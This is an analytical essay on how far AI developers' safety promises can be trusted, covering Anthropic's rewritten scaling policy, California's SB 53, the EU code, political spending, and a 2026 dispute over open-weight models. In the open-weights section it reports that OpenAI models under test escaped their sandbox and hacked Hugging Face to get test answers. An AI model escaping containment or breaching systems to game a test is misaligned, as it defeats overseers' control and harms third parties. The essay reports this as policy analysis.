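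Better drafting could fix most of this. The policy could name the competitors that count and the tests that show a model is highly capable. An independent body could decide whether the condition holds, using evidence from embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting access to a company's systems. The policy could also say what happens if a company refuses to provide evidence. To avoid the deadlock, several companies could sign identical promises that take effect together once an agreed number have signed, as many treaties do.

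### Anthropic as a coalition partner

Version 3.0 makes Anthropic easier to deal with in one respect, because partners now know that it does not intend to slow down alone and can plan accordingly. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to think it was better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. Anthropic also held back Mythos Preview only weeks after the rewrite, so it was still willing to accept commercial costs. Later that April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects much of its board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

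But a partner also needs to know that Anthropic's current promises will last, and the rewritten policy gives it reason to doubt that they will. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can propose any change, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect, so a partner that had slowed down in reliance on the policy could learn of its withdrawal that same day. Six months' notice would help a great deal, and a sincere company could give it with fairly little difficulty.

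A modest loss of trust can change a rival's decision. If a rival's estimate of the chance that Anthropic would slow fell from 0.75 to 0.6, it would be below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example. The rival would then switch from slowing to racing, even though it still thought Anthropic more likely than not to keep its word.

The damage may also spread to other companies. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding Anthropic's new reports. The AI Safety Index's graders found weaker pause pledges at other leading companies by the summer. But Anthropic may not have caused this, since the clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind predate version 3.0.

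Karnofsky foresaw that regulators might dismiss the industry's safety recommendations as empty talk, since the companies did not plan to follow them on their own. Regulators might also conclude that they could not leave safety to the companies. He thought both conclusions were mostly true.

### California's SB 53

By then California had begun to attach legal consequences to published promises. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover topics such as danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but the company sets the thresholds.

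A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, or about whether the company is following its framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

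SB 53 would allow a rewrite like Anthropic's, since a company may lower its standards as long as it explains why. But the company may not leave the old promise on its website and ignore it. The law therefore makes it riskier to break a promise quietly than to withdraw it openly, which helps coalition partners because they can at least respond to a withdrawal they know about.

The $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and far less for the leading developers. That is much too small to change the payoffs in a race. More importantly, a public official can now investigate a broken promise and ask a court to rule on it, which nobody could do in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

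An allegation against OpenAI soon showed how hard such a ruling might be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaching SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required such a model to have safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and that the company had released it without them.

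OpenAI denied any breach and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work by itself for long periods. It said its tests had not shown that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI may have meant this when it wrote the framework, but readers can rely only on the words. If a company can settle every ambiguity in its own favour after a release, it has promised very little. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not require them to treat safety frameworks that way. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by publishing its reading as an amendment before the release.

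### The European code

The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models whether or not they have promised anything. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. In its safety and security chapter, as METR quotes it, signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

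Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. Anthropic therefore remains committed in Europe to something close to the promise it later removed from its own policy. Each signatory still decides what is acceptable, but it must justify that decision to a regulator.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. For a safety coalition the chapter it accepted is the one that matters, so its partial signature should not count heavily against it. Meta signed none of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Refusing did not free Meta from the Act, and a company that thinks a text unworkable is right not to sign it. However, Meta then has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties. DeepSeek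 and Alibaba were not among the early signatories either.

The signatures are weak evidence of sincerity, because the European Commission offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Penalties under the Act are much heavier than California's, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

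Outsiders benefit less from the code. Signatories give their full safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only if this is needed to deal with the risks. Mistral could therefore comply with the code without publishing the framework it promised at Seoul. A regulator might have good reason to trust Mistral, but Mistral's rivals could not see why.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

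In the United States, a much older law may also cover safety promises. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers, even if no law required the safeguard. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean the FTC has found wrongdoing.

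Consumer law probably gives little protection to the pledges that safety coalitions most depend on, such as a pledge to pause the training of a future model. The FTC generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. A false claim about privacy or child safety could easily meet that test, but a pause pledge probably would not, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis.

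### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If regulators can punish a company for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one, its lawyers have a reason to advise against making promises. Some events since SB 53 fit this worry. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and replaced firm commitments on future safeguards with a roadmap of goals that it says are not "hard commitments". It addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

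OpenAI has made a similar division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its obligations under the Californian and European rules, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. In announcing the new document, OpenAI called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Companies can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, since the laws use their own definitions and thresholds. But a company could argue that SB 53's duty to comply applies only to the document written to meet the legal requirements. Its more ambitious promises would then have weaker legal protection, although the ban on misleading statements could still cover them.

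Other evidence suggests that liability is not the main cause. Karnofsky had been pushing for Anthropic's rewrite for about a year, starting well before California passed SB 53, and neither his account nor the company's gives liability as a reason. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised in 2025 predates any penalty. The Californian fine is also too small to explain much, since a company that saw a 10% chance of breaking a promise once would expect to pay at most $100,000. The European fines are large enough to make companies more cautious, and the cost of an investigation or a lawsuit could matter more than any fine.

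Legislators can reduce the incentive to stay silent by requiring every large developer to make certain promises. SB 53 does this only in part, because it lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets companies choose how strict to be. The European code goes further by requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. A signatory can't escape these duties by writing a vaguer policy, though it can still set its own limit too high.

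## Lobbying and election money set against safety statements

The companies that make safety promises also influence which laws back up those promises. They lobby legislatures, and in 2026 they, their executives and their investors put well over $100 million into US elections. All of them say they favour sensible regulation, and outsiders can also look at where the money goes to find out what each one means by that.

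### Positions on state and federal law

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harms and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad and likely to stifle innovation (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025, and New York adopted similar duties in its RAISE Act. The companies have also fought over federal pre-emption, in which Congress stops states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate removed it.

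| | SB 1047 | SB 53 and RAISE | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tentative support after amendments | Supported both | Against, unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Welcomed both once signed | Supported the moratorium |
| Google | Asked for major changes | – | In favour, for frontier models |
| Meta | Opposed | Called SB 53 a positive step once signed | Objects to a patchwork of state rules |
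| Microsoft | – | – | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised both | Supported the moratorium |

A dash means the company did not campaign prominently on the bills in its own name. Trade associations lobbied against the state bills, and a company can benefit from that lobbying without making a statement that anyone could later hold against it.

Opponents of state laws usually argue that one national standard is better than fifty different ones, which is reasonable because a model released in one state is available in all of them. But the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal safety standard. Fortune (2025) reported that both OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported it. A company that only wanted national rules had little reason to do so unless it expected Congress to act soon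 afterwards.

OpenAI's position has since moved. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing of models before release but that the "right version matters a lot", according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Around the same time, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn much of SB 53 and RAISE into federal law and permanently pre-empt the states. Such a bill is a better test than the moratorium because a company can support it and still get its single standard.

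Anthropic has also changed what it asks for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company at first feared badly aimed laws, so it focused on transparency and helped to pass SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law. Amodei now wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and wants the government to have the power to block their release. He promises "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals and calls them "first steps to signal our seriousness".

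### Two rival networks

Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections. Leading the Future, the first large one for AI, began in August 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave it $25 million and pledged $25 million more. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, an OpenAI investor, gave a combined $50 million, according to the federal filings cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

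Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for AI and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs argued that bad policy would put America's economic strength and national security at risk. Leading the Future's two strategists have described themselves as David against a large collection of nonprofits, media outlets and rival executives. They had raised far more than their opponents when the campaign began, but they did not keep that lead.

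The opposing network, Public First, started a few months later and supports stricter rules. It consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and several allied super PACs. The nonprofit said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, as Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers credited a backlash against Leading the Future.

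Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing the first donation that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and pointed to the "vast resources" behind groups that opposed safeguards. Many news outlets assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the use of the February donation in federal elections. The company disclosed this only after reporters asked whether the donation complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors.

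For two months, Public First benefited from appearing to have more money to spend on elections than it did. In July, Anthropic stated the restriction plainly and extended it to state and local races. Anthropic asks others to be transparent, so it should have stated the restriction plainly in February.

The restriction also separates Anthropic from the election less than it seems to. Tax rules forbid a nonprofit like Public First Action from making election work its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on that work. On that reading, each dollar of Anthropic's that the group spends on public education lets it spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. The line between public education and election work is also blurred. The group ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer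 and asking voters to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". An advertisement like that may not count as political activity, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

### The Bores primary

The two networks backed opposing sides in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent $15 million in support, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. Rogelberg puts the total from all groups favouring safety rules at $19 million.

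Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores and told both companies' allies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future therefore helped to defeat a candidate who had written a law it disliked, but the winner supports the same policy. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to other politicians. One side warns them that they will become targets if they regulate AI without consulting the industry, and the other promises them support if they do. By this reasoning, the $8 million could still have been well spent if other legislators took the warning seriously.

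Events since June suggest that many did not. The race brought new donors and volunteers to the safety side and embarrassed Leading the Future's backers. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

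### What the money bought in November

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Won | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future has a higher win rate than Public First, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator who lost a seat the party had expected to hold.

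Winning candidates did not always adopt their donors' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then endorsed state AI rules. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, called for "federal guardrails". These positions could mean that the money was wasted, but they are also some evidence for the group's claim that it does not oppose all regulation.

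The results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that advertisements funded by AI money usually avoided the subject of AI, instead praising Donald Trump to Republicans and promising Democrats to resist him. Polls are a better guide to voters' views. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, although AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues in another survey earlier in the year.

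### Meta's committees

Meta has concentrated on the states, where elections are cheaper and where most AI laws have so far passed. It gave $45 million to a committee that can operate in several states and $20 million to one for California, according to filings described in Freeman (2026), *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*. Two further committees, one supporting Republicans and the other Democrats, began with races in Texas and Illinois. In October, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported that Meta had got back $25 million of the money.

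Meta justifies the spending by arguing that conflicting state rules would burden the industry, the same argument that it and others make for pre-emption. To its credit, Meta has been open about who is paying, so there is no question of whether an executive was acting privately. A Meta vice-president runs the California committee, which is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and the initials of the first four words spell "Meta".

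It is harder to tell what the spending implies about safety, because state legislatures also regulate social media and data centres, and Meta has three data centres under construction in Texas. A candidate who suits Meta on those subjects might still support strict testing of frontier models. Google also spent heavily in California, where technology interests supplied at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups active in legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

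### Reading preferences from spending

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from choices that require them to give something up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Leading the Future have all spoken in favour of regulation, in words that fit almost any bill. But a donor who spends money to defeat a particular candidate takes a side, and can't spend that money on anything else. The choice of target is the most useful information. Leading the Future could have opposed any of hundreds of candidates, and it spent the most against one who wrote a safety law for frontier developers.

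But a personal donation does not necessarily reflect the position of the donor's company. Gold (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that OpenAI told its staff in February it would not fund political groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. In June, OpenAI said that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" (*Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, 2026).

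This defence is only partly convincing. OpenAI's president helps run the company, so the president's preferences are relevant to predicting what it will do, even if the donation was personal. OpenAI's head of global policy was also reportedly involved in conceiving the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Still, an executive's donation is weaker evidence about a company than a donation from the company itself. The same applies to Anthropic. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC, and Anthropic's employees gave more, but the company's $40 million is the best evidence of its policy.

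OpenAI employees warned managers that the donation was damaging the company's reputation and could drive staff to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's summary (2026) of internal messages that Lovely (2026) obtained for *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Brockman then decided not to pay the second $25 million and expressed regret that the group's activities had reflected badly on OpenAI. In Fearon's terms, the staff were an audience that could punish a gap between words and conduct, which the public rarely can. They succeeded only after the Bores race was over and half of the pledge had been paid.

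A donation can also show what a company wants without showing why. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hinder its competitors. Anthropic replies that the laws it supports would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself and would exempt smaller developers. The exemption answers only part of the charge, because a developer just above the threshold would have to pay for much the same testing out of far less revenue. But a government power to block dangerous models would first affect whichever developer has the most capable one, and that has often been Anthropic.

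The sums are also too small to prove much. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the spring, about 24,000 times the $40 million it gave. A company acting only out of self-interest would pay that for a favourable law, so the donations are good evidence of which laws Anthropic prefers but weak evidence that its safety concerns are sincere. The money spent against regulation has the same weakness. Reuters notes that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits by delaying new models, which gives Andreessen Horowitz a financial reason to oppose strict requirements whether or not it sincerely fears losing to China.

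Some of the spending may also be defensive. Kovacevich doubts that Leading the Future would exist if Anthropic had not promoted state laws, and Anthropic justified its first donation by pointing to the money on the other side. Altman, who planned no donations in 2026, said in June that companies under attack from their competitors' money had to be able to fight back, but that he would prefer to see money leave politics altogether (Investor.bg, citing Bloomberg). This resembles the race that safety coalitions are supposed to prevent, because each side could prefer a world with no AI super PACs and still fund one.

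### Partners who fund opposite campaigns

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the White House, Seoul and European commitments and belong to the same industry body for sharing safety research. In September 2026, Brockman signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf while Leading the Future was still spending the Brockmans' money on congressional races.

Companies that disagree about state law can in principle still exchange information about dangerous capabilities, because the exchange requires little trust and each company gains from it whatever Congress does. An agreement to slow down requires much more trust, which the election fight damages. A developer that watches a rival's president pay to defeat a legislator who wrote a safety law will probably think the rival less likely to hold back, perhaps so unlikely that slowing down no longer makes sense.

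The dispute over pre-emption matters even more, because it concerns the penalties that could make promises believable. If Congress pre-empted laws such as SB 53 without an equally strong replacement, coalition members would again have to rely on one another's word. Congress could avoid this by first enacting stronger safeguards, which is Anthropic's condition, or by passing a strict federal law of the kind OpenAI says it could accept. The two companies' stated positions are now close enough that they could support the same bill. Their partners would learn more from joint support for a specific text, including its penalties, than they have from either company's donations.

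The money has also made it harder for any group of developers to claim to act for the public. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group that opposes Leading the Future, accused some industry leaders of wanting to "pay lip service to regulation" while financing a campaign against the candidates who would write it. Lasher rejected both networks, including the one that agreed with Lasher's policy. A legislator who equally distrusts companies that ask for regulation and companies that resist it has little reason to let them set limits among themselves.

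## The July 2026 dispute over open-weight models

In one week of July 2026, nearly every large American AI company took a public position on open-weight models. They were responding to the same accident and the same threat of government action, so their statements are unusually easy to compare.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website on which developers share open-weight models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging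 Face to get the test answers. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days.

Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading closed models, but the analysis required submitting the attacker's commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

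Later accounts gave the Chinese model, GLM 5.2, more credit than Hugging Face did. Nvidia wrote that Hugging Face had used it to "contain the intrusion", and Perrigo reported that Hugging Face could not have detected the break-in without it. Hugging Face credited the model only with the analysis and said that its own monitoring system, which also uses language models, had raised the alarm. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

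The Trump administration was already considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July, the same month that a Chinese model helped the victim of an American company's accident. That month the Beijing company Moonshot AI had introduced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and would be available for anyone to download. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. The White House's science and technology director accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, meaning training its own model on Fable's outputs. Moonshot denied this, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026).

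### What the signers of the open letter argued

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that Microsoft organised, appeared on 24 July. Its signers argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying the highest prices for every task. They wrote that open weights also increase competition between model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They also argued that customers gain control because they can adapt a model to their needs, keep their data to themselves and avoid dependence on one supplier.

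Hardly anyone disputed these economic points, but the safety argument was more contentious. The signers conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of their models and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they denied that closed models are safe by default, arguing that these models can be stolen, misused by customers, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argued that if a few companies hold all the most capable models, each company is a single point of failure. With an open model, they said, many independent researchers can look for and fix weaknesses, as programmers have done with open-source software for decades.

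The comparison with open-source software is only partly sound. When programmers find a flaw in an open-source program, they publish a corrected version, and users have good reason to install it. Researchers who find that a model will help with an attack can also publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Outside scrutiny therefore helps people who want a safe model much more than it hinders people who want a dangerous one.

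OpenAI's accident supports both sides of this argument. The models broke into another company even though their weights were private. However, OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model and restricted access to it, which nobody could have done if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

The signers asked policymakers for modest things: wider access to computing power, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They did not say when a restriction would stop being premature. They favoured "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but the wording leaves unclear whether a danger shown in a laboratory test, before anyone is hurt, would count. A company could therefore sign the letter whether it supported mandatory testing or opposed every rule until after a disaster.

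This vagueness probably helped the letter spread. It had 25 signatories at first and 50 within a day, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 by the following Monday, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August. Microsoft stopped adding names after more than 270. OpenAI signed soon after publication, and Google signed over the weekend. Amazon and SpaceX also appear on the list that Microsoft published in August. Signing required almost nothing of a company, and many of the signatories buy AI models instead of making them. The length of the list is therefore better evidence that customers want cheap models than that open models are safe.

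### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July, three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open tools for defending software and AI agents. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* lists 37 founding members, including Hugging Face, IBM, Thinking Machines and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not join, although Meta had been among the first to sign the letter.

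Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes what the members contributed. Nvidia provided models, data and research software that makes an AI agent's actions easier to test and trace. Microsoft contributed a system in which several AI agents search for exploitable bugs and debate whether the bugs are real. Hewlett Packard Enterprise works on cryptographic identities that let a company verify which agent is asking for access, and IBM and Red Hat supply digitally signed patches. Hugging Face offered Safetensors, a file format for model weights that cannot carry hidden code. SpaceX's AI division published the code of its programming agent and said it planned to release the weights of its Grok models. Developers had already used Safetensors and the identity standards for years, but that does not make the tools less useful.

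The alliance is a safety coalition only in a limited sense. Its members share tools, but the announcement does not require them to test models before release or to withhold dangerous ones. Sharing tools, like exchanging information about dangerous capabilities, requires little trust.

The alliance also has a political purpose. The announcement calls for governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in October that the company was trying to "get in front of this conversation" about new laws, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). When asked whether the alliance was merely symbolic, Weatherford said its success depended on the participants and pointed to how many there were. By then it had more than 100 members, and the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that now ran it, was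 vetting hundreds of applicants. A list of security flaws that members had found and fixed together would have been better evidence that the alliance was more than symbolic.

The absence of the largest closed-model developers is weak evidence about their willingness to cooperate on security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia had all joined an earlier group, the Coalition for Secure AI.

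### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic, which had not signed, published a response late on 27 July under Dario Amodei's name. Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not prevent this, because such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret. Amodei also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may add to that danger because developers lose control of weights they release, as the signers had conceded. But banning American businesses from using them would not help much either, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate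 American businesses.

Anthropic instead wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to act against large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei accepts that testing would only work if it were global, and thinks China might agree to some testing because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

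| | The open letter | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on open-weight models | Against | Against |
| Access, competition and customer control | Open weights improve all of them | Largely agrees |
| After release | Developer loses control | Developer loses control |
| Distillation | Protect ordinary uses, act against unlawful ones | Act against industrial-scale operations |
| Chip sales to China | Not mentioned | Stop them |
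| Testing before release | Favours evaluation, does not say who must do it | Mandatory for all sufficiently capable models |
| Who gains more from wide access | Defenders | Unknown, and possibly attackers |

The two texts agree only loosely about distillation. Both call for targeted legal and commercial measures, but the signers stressed that distillation is a normal technique and did not say what would make it unlawful. Anthropic, as the alleged victim in the Moonshot case, would presumably define unlawful distillation differently from a company that trains its models partly on the outputs of others.

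Anthropic's proposals would also affect open models more than its opposition to a ban suggests. Limits on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open models. An open model might also have more trouble passing the same safety test, because users can remove its safeguards, while an equally capable closed model might pass because of its developer's monitoring. Amodei points to research on safer ways of training open models, which could narrow that gap. Until it does, Anthropic can sincerely oppose a ban and still support rules that would keep some open models off the market.

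### Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers

In his reply, Amodei rejected the claim, which he attributed to the letter, that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". The signers had written a little more cautiously that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They still expected defenders to benefit, while Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. Which side benefits more probably differs between cybersecurity and biology.

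The signers have a good case in cybersecurity. Finding a flaw in a program is as useful to its owner as to an attacker, and one update can protect every user who installs it. When OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software, OpenAI reported the flaw so the company could fix it. Owners can also search their code before release, when attackers have not yet seen it. Hugging Face's experience shows that closed models may be unavailable to a defender during an attack.

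That was a single incident, though, and open weights were not the only remedy. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. If Hugging Face had already belonged to such a programme, the filters might not have stopped it. But a provider is unlikely to approve every small company before it is attacked, and a defender using a hosted model has to send its data, perhaps including stolen passwords, to another firm. A defender with the hardware to run an open model needs no approval and can keep its data on its own systems.

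Attackers have the same freedom. Perrigo reported a common estimate that open models were three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the attack. If that was right, anyone would be able to download an equally capable model between late October 2026 and late January 2027. The gap may be wider for hacking, since Kimi K3 was far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Defenders can use the interval to search their systems for flaws with the best closed models. But many organisations install updates late or never, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw they have missed.

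Defenders look worse off in biology than in cybersecurity. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Health services have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, with no equivalent of a software update. The letter doesn't answer this concern because its signers discussed attackers only in connection with cybersecurity, which is also what the alliance works on.

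Amodei's argument is about what models may become able to do. Anthropic's own evidence on this is mixed, since the long laboratory trial it supported, mentioned earlier, gave ambiguous results. The argument also leaves out the benefits of better models to vaccine researchers. But a pandemic could kill so many people, and a defence would take so long, that even a small chance of a model making one easier to cause would justify precautions that would be excessive for most hacking tools.

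The signers could therefore be right about cybersecurity and Amodei right about biology. That would not resolve the dispute, because a developer that publishes a model's weights to help people defend against hackers also gives everyone the model's knowledge of biology, unless it first finds a way to remove the dangerous part.

### Testing before release

Amodei wants tests to settle whether a particular model is too dangerous, instead of anyone presuming the answer. Whether this is worth the delay depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the delay costs 5 units, that releasing a dangerous open model would do 1,000 units of harm, and that testers catch half of all dangerous models. Testing first is worthwhile if the probability *p* that the model is dangerous satisfies

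*p* × 0.5 × 1,000 > 5,

which means that *p* must be above 1%. A small university model would be far below that, which supports the exemption Amodei proposes. Now suppose that the model is closed and its developer can withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, limiting the harm to 200 units. The threshold rises to 5%. An open model therefore needs testing at a lower level of suspicion than a closed one, even if the two are equally likely to be dangerous. The difference shrinks if the closed developer guards its weights badly, since a developer cannot withdraw a stolen copy either.

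The result also depends on how much harm a delay would do, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks it would do a lot. In a manifesto described in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk and let foreign models race ahead. Defenders would also lose more from a delay if attackers already had comparable models. If the delay did 20 units of harm instead of 5, the threshold for the open model would be 4%. The harm from delay is a reason to test quickly and set a high capability threshold, but it is a weak reason not to test the most capable models at all.

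Tests can show whether a model would help an attacker, but not how many hospitals and banks would use it to defend themselves once it was free. They therefore cannot settle everything that Amodei hopes they will. Someone still has to weigh the danger found in testing against a defensive benefit that nobody can measure in advance.

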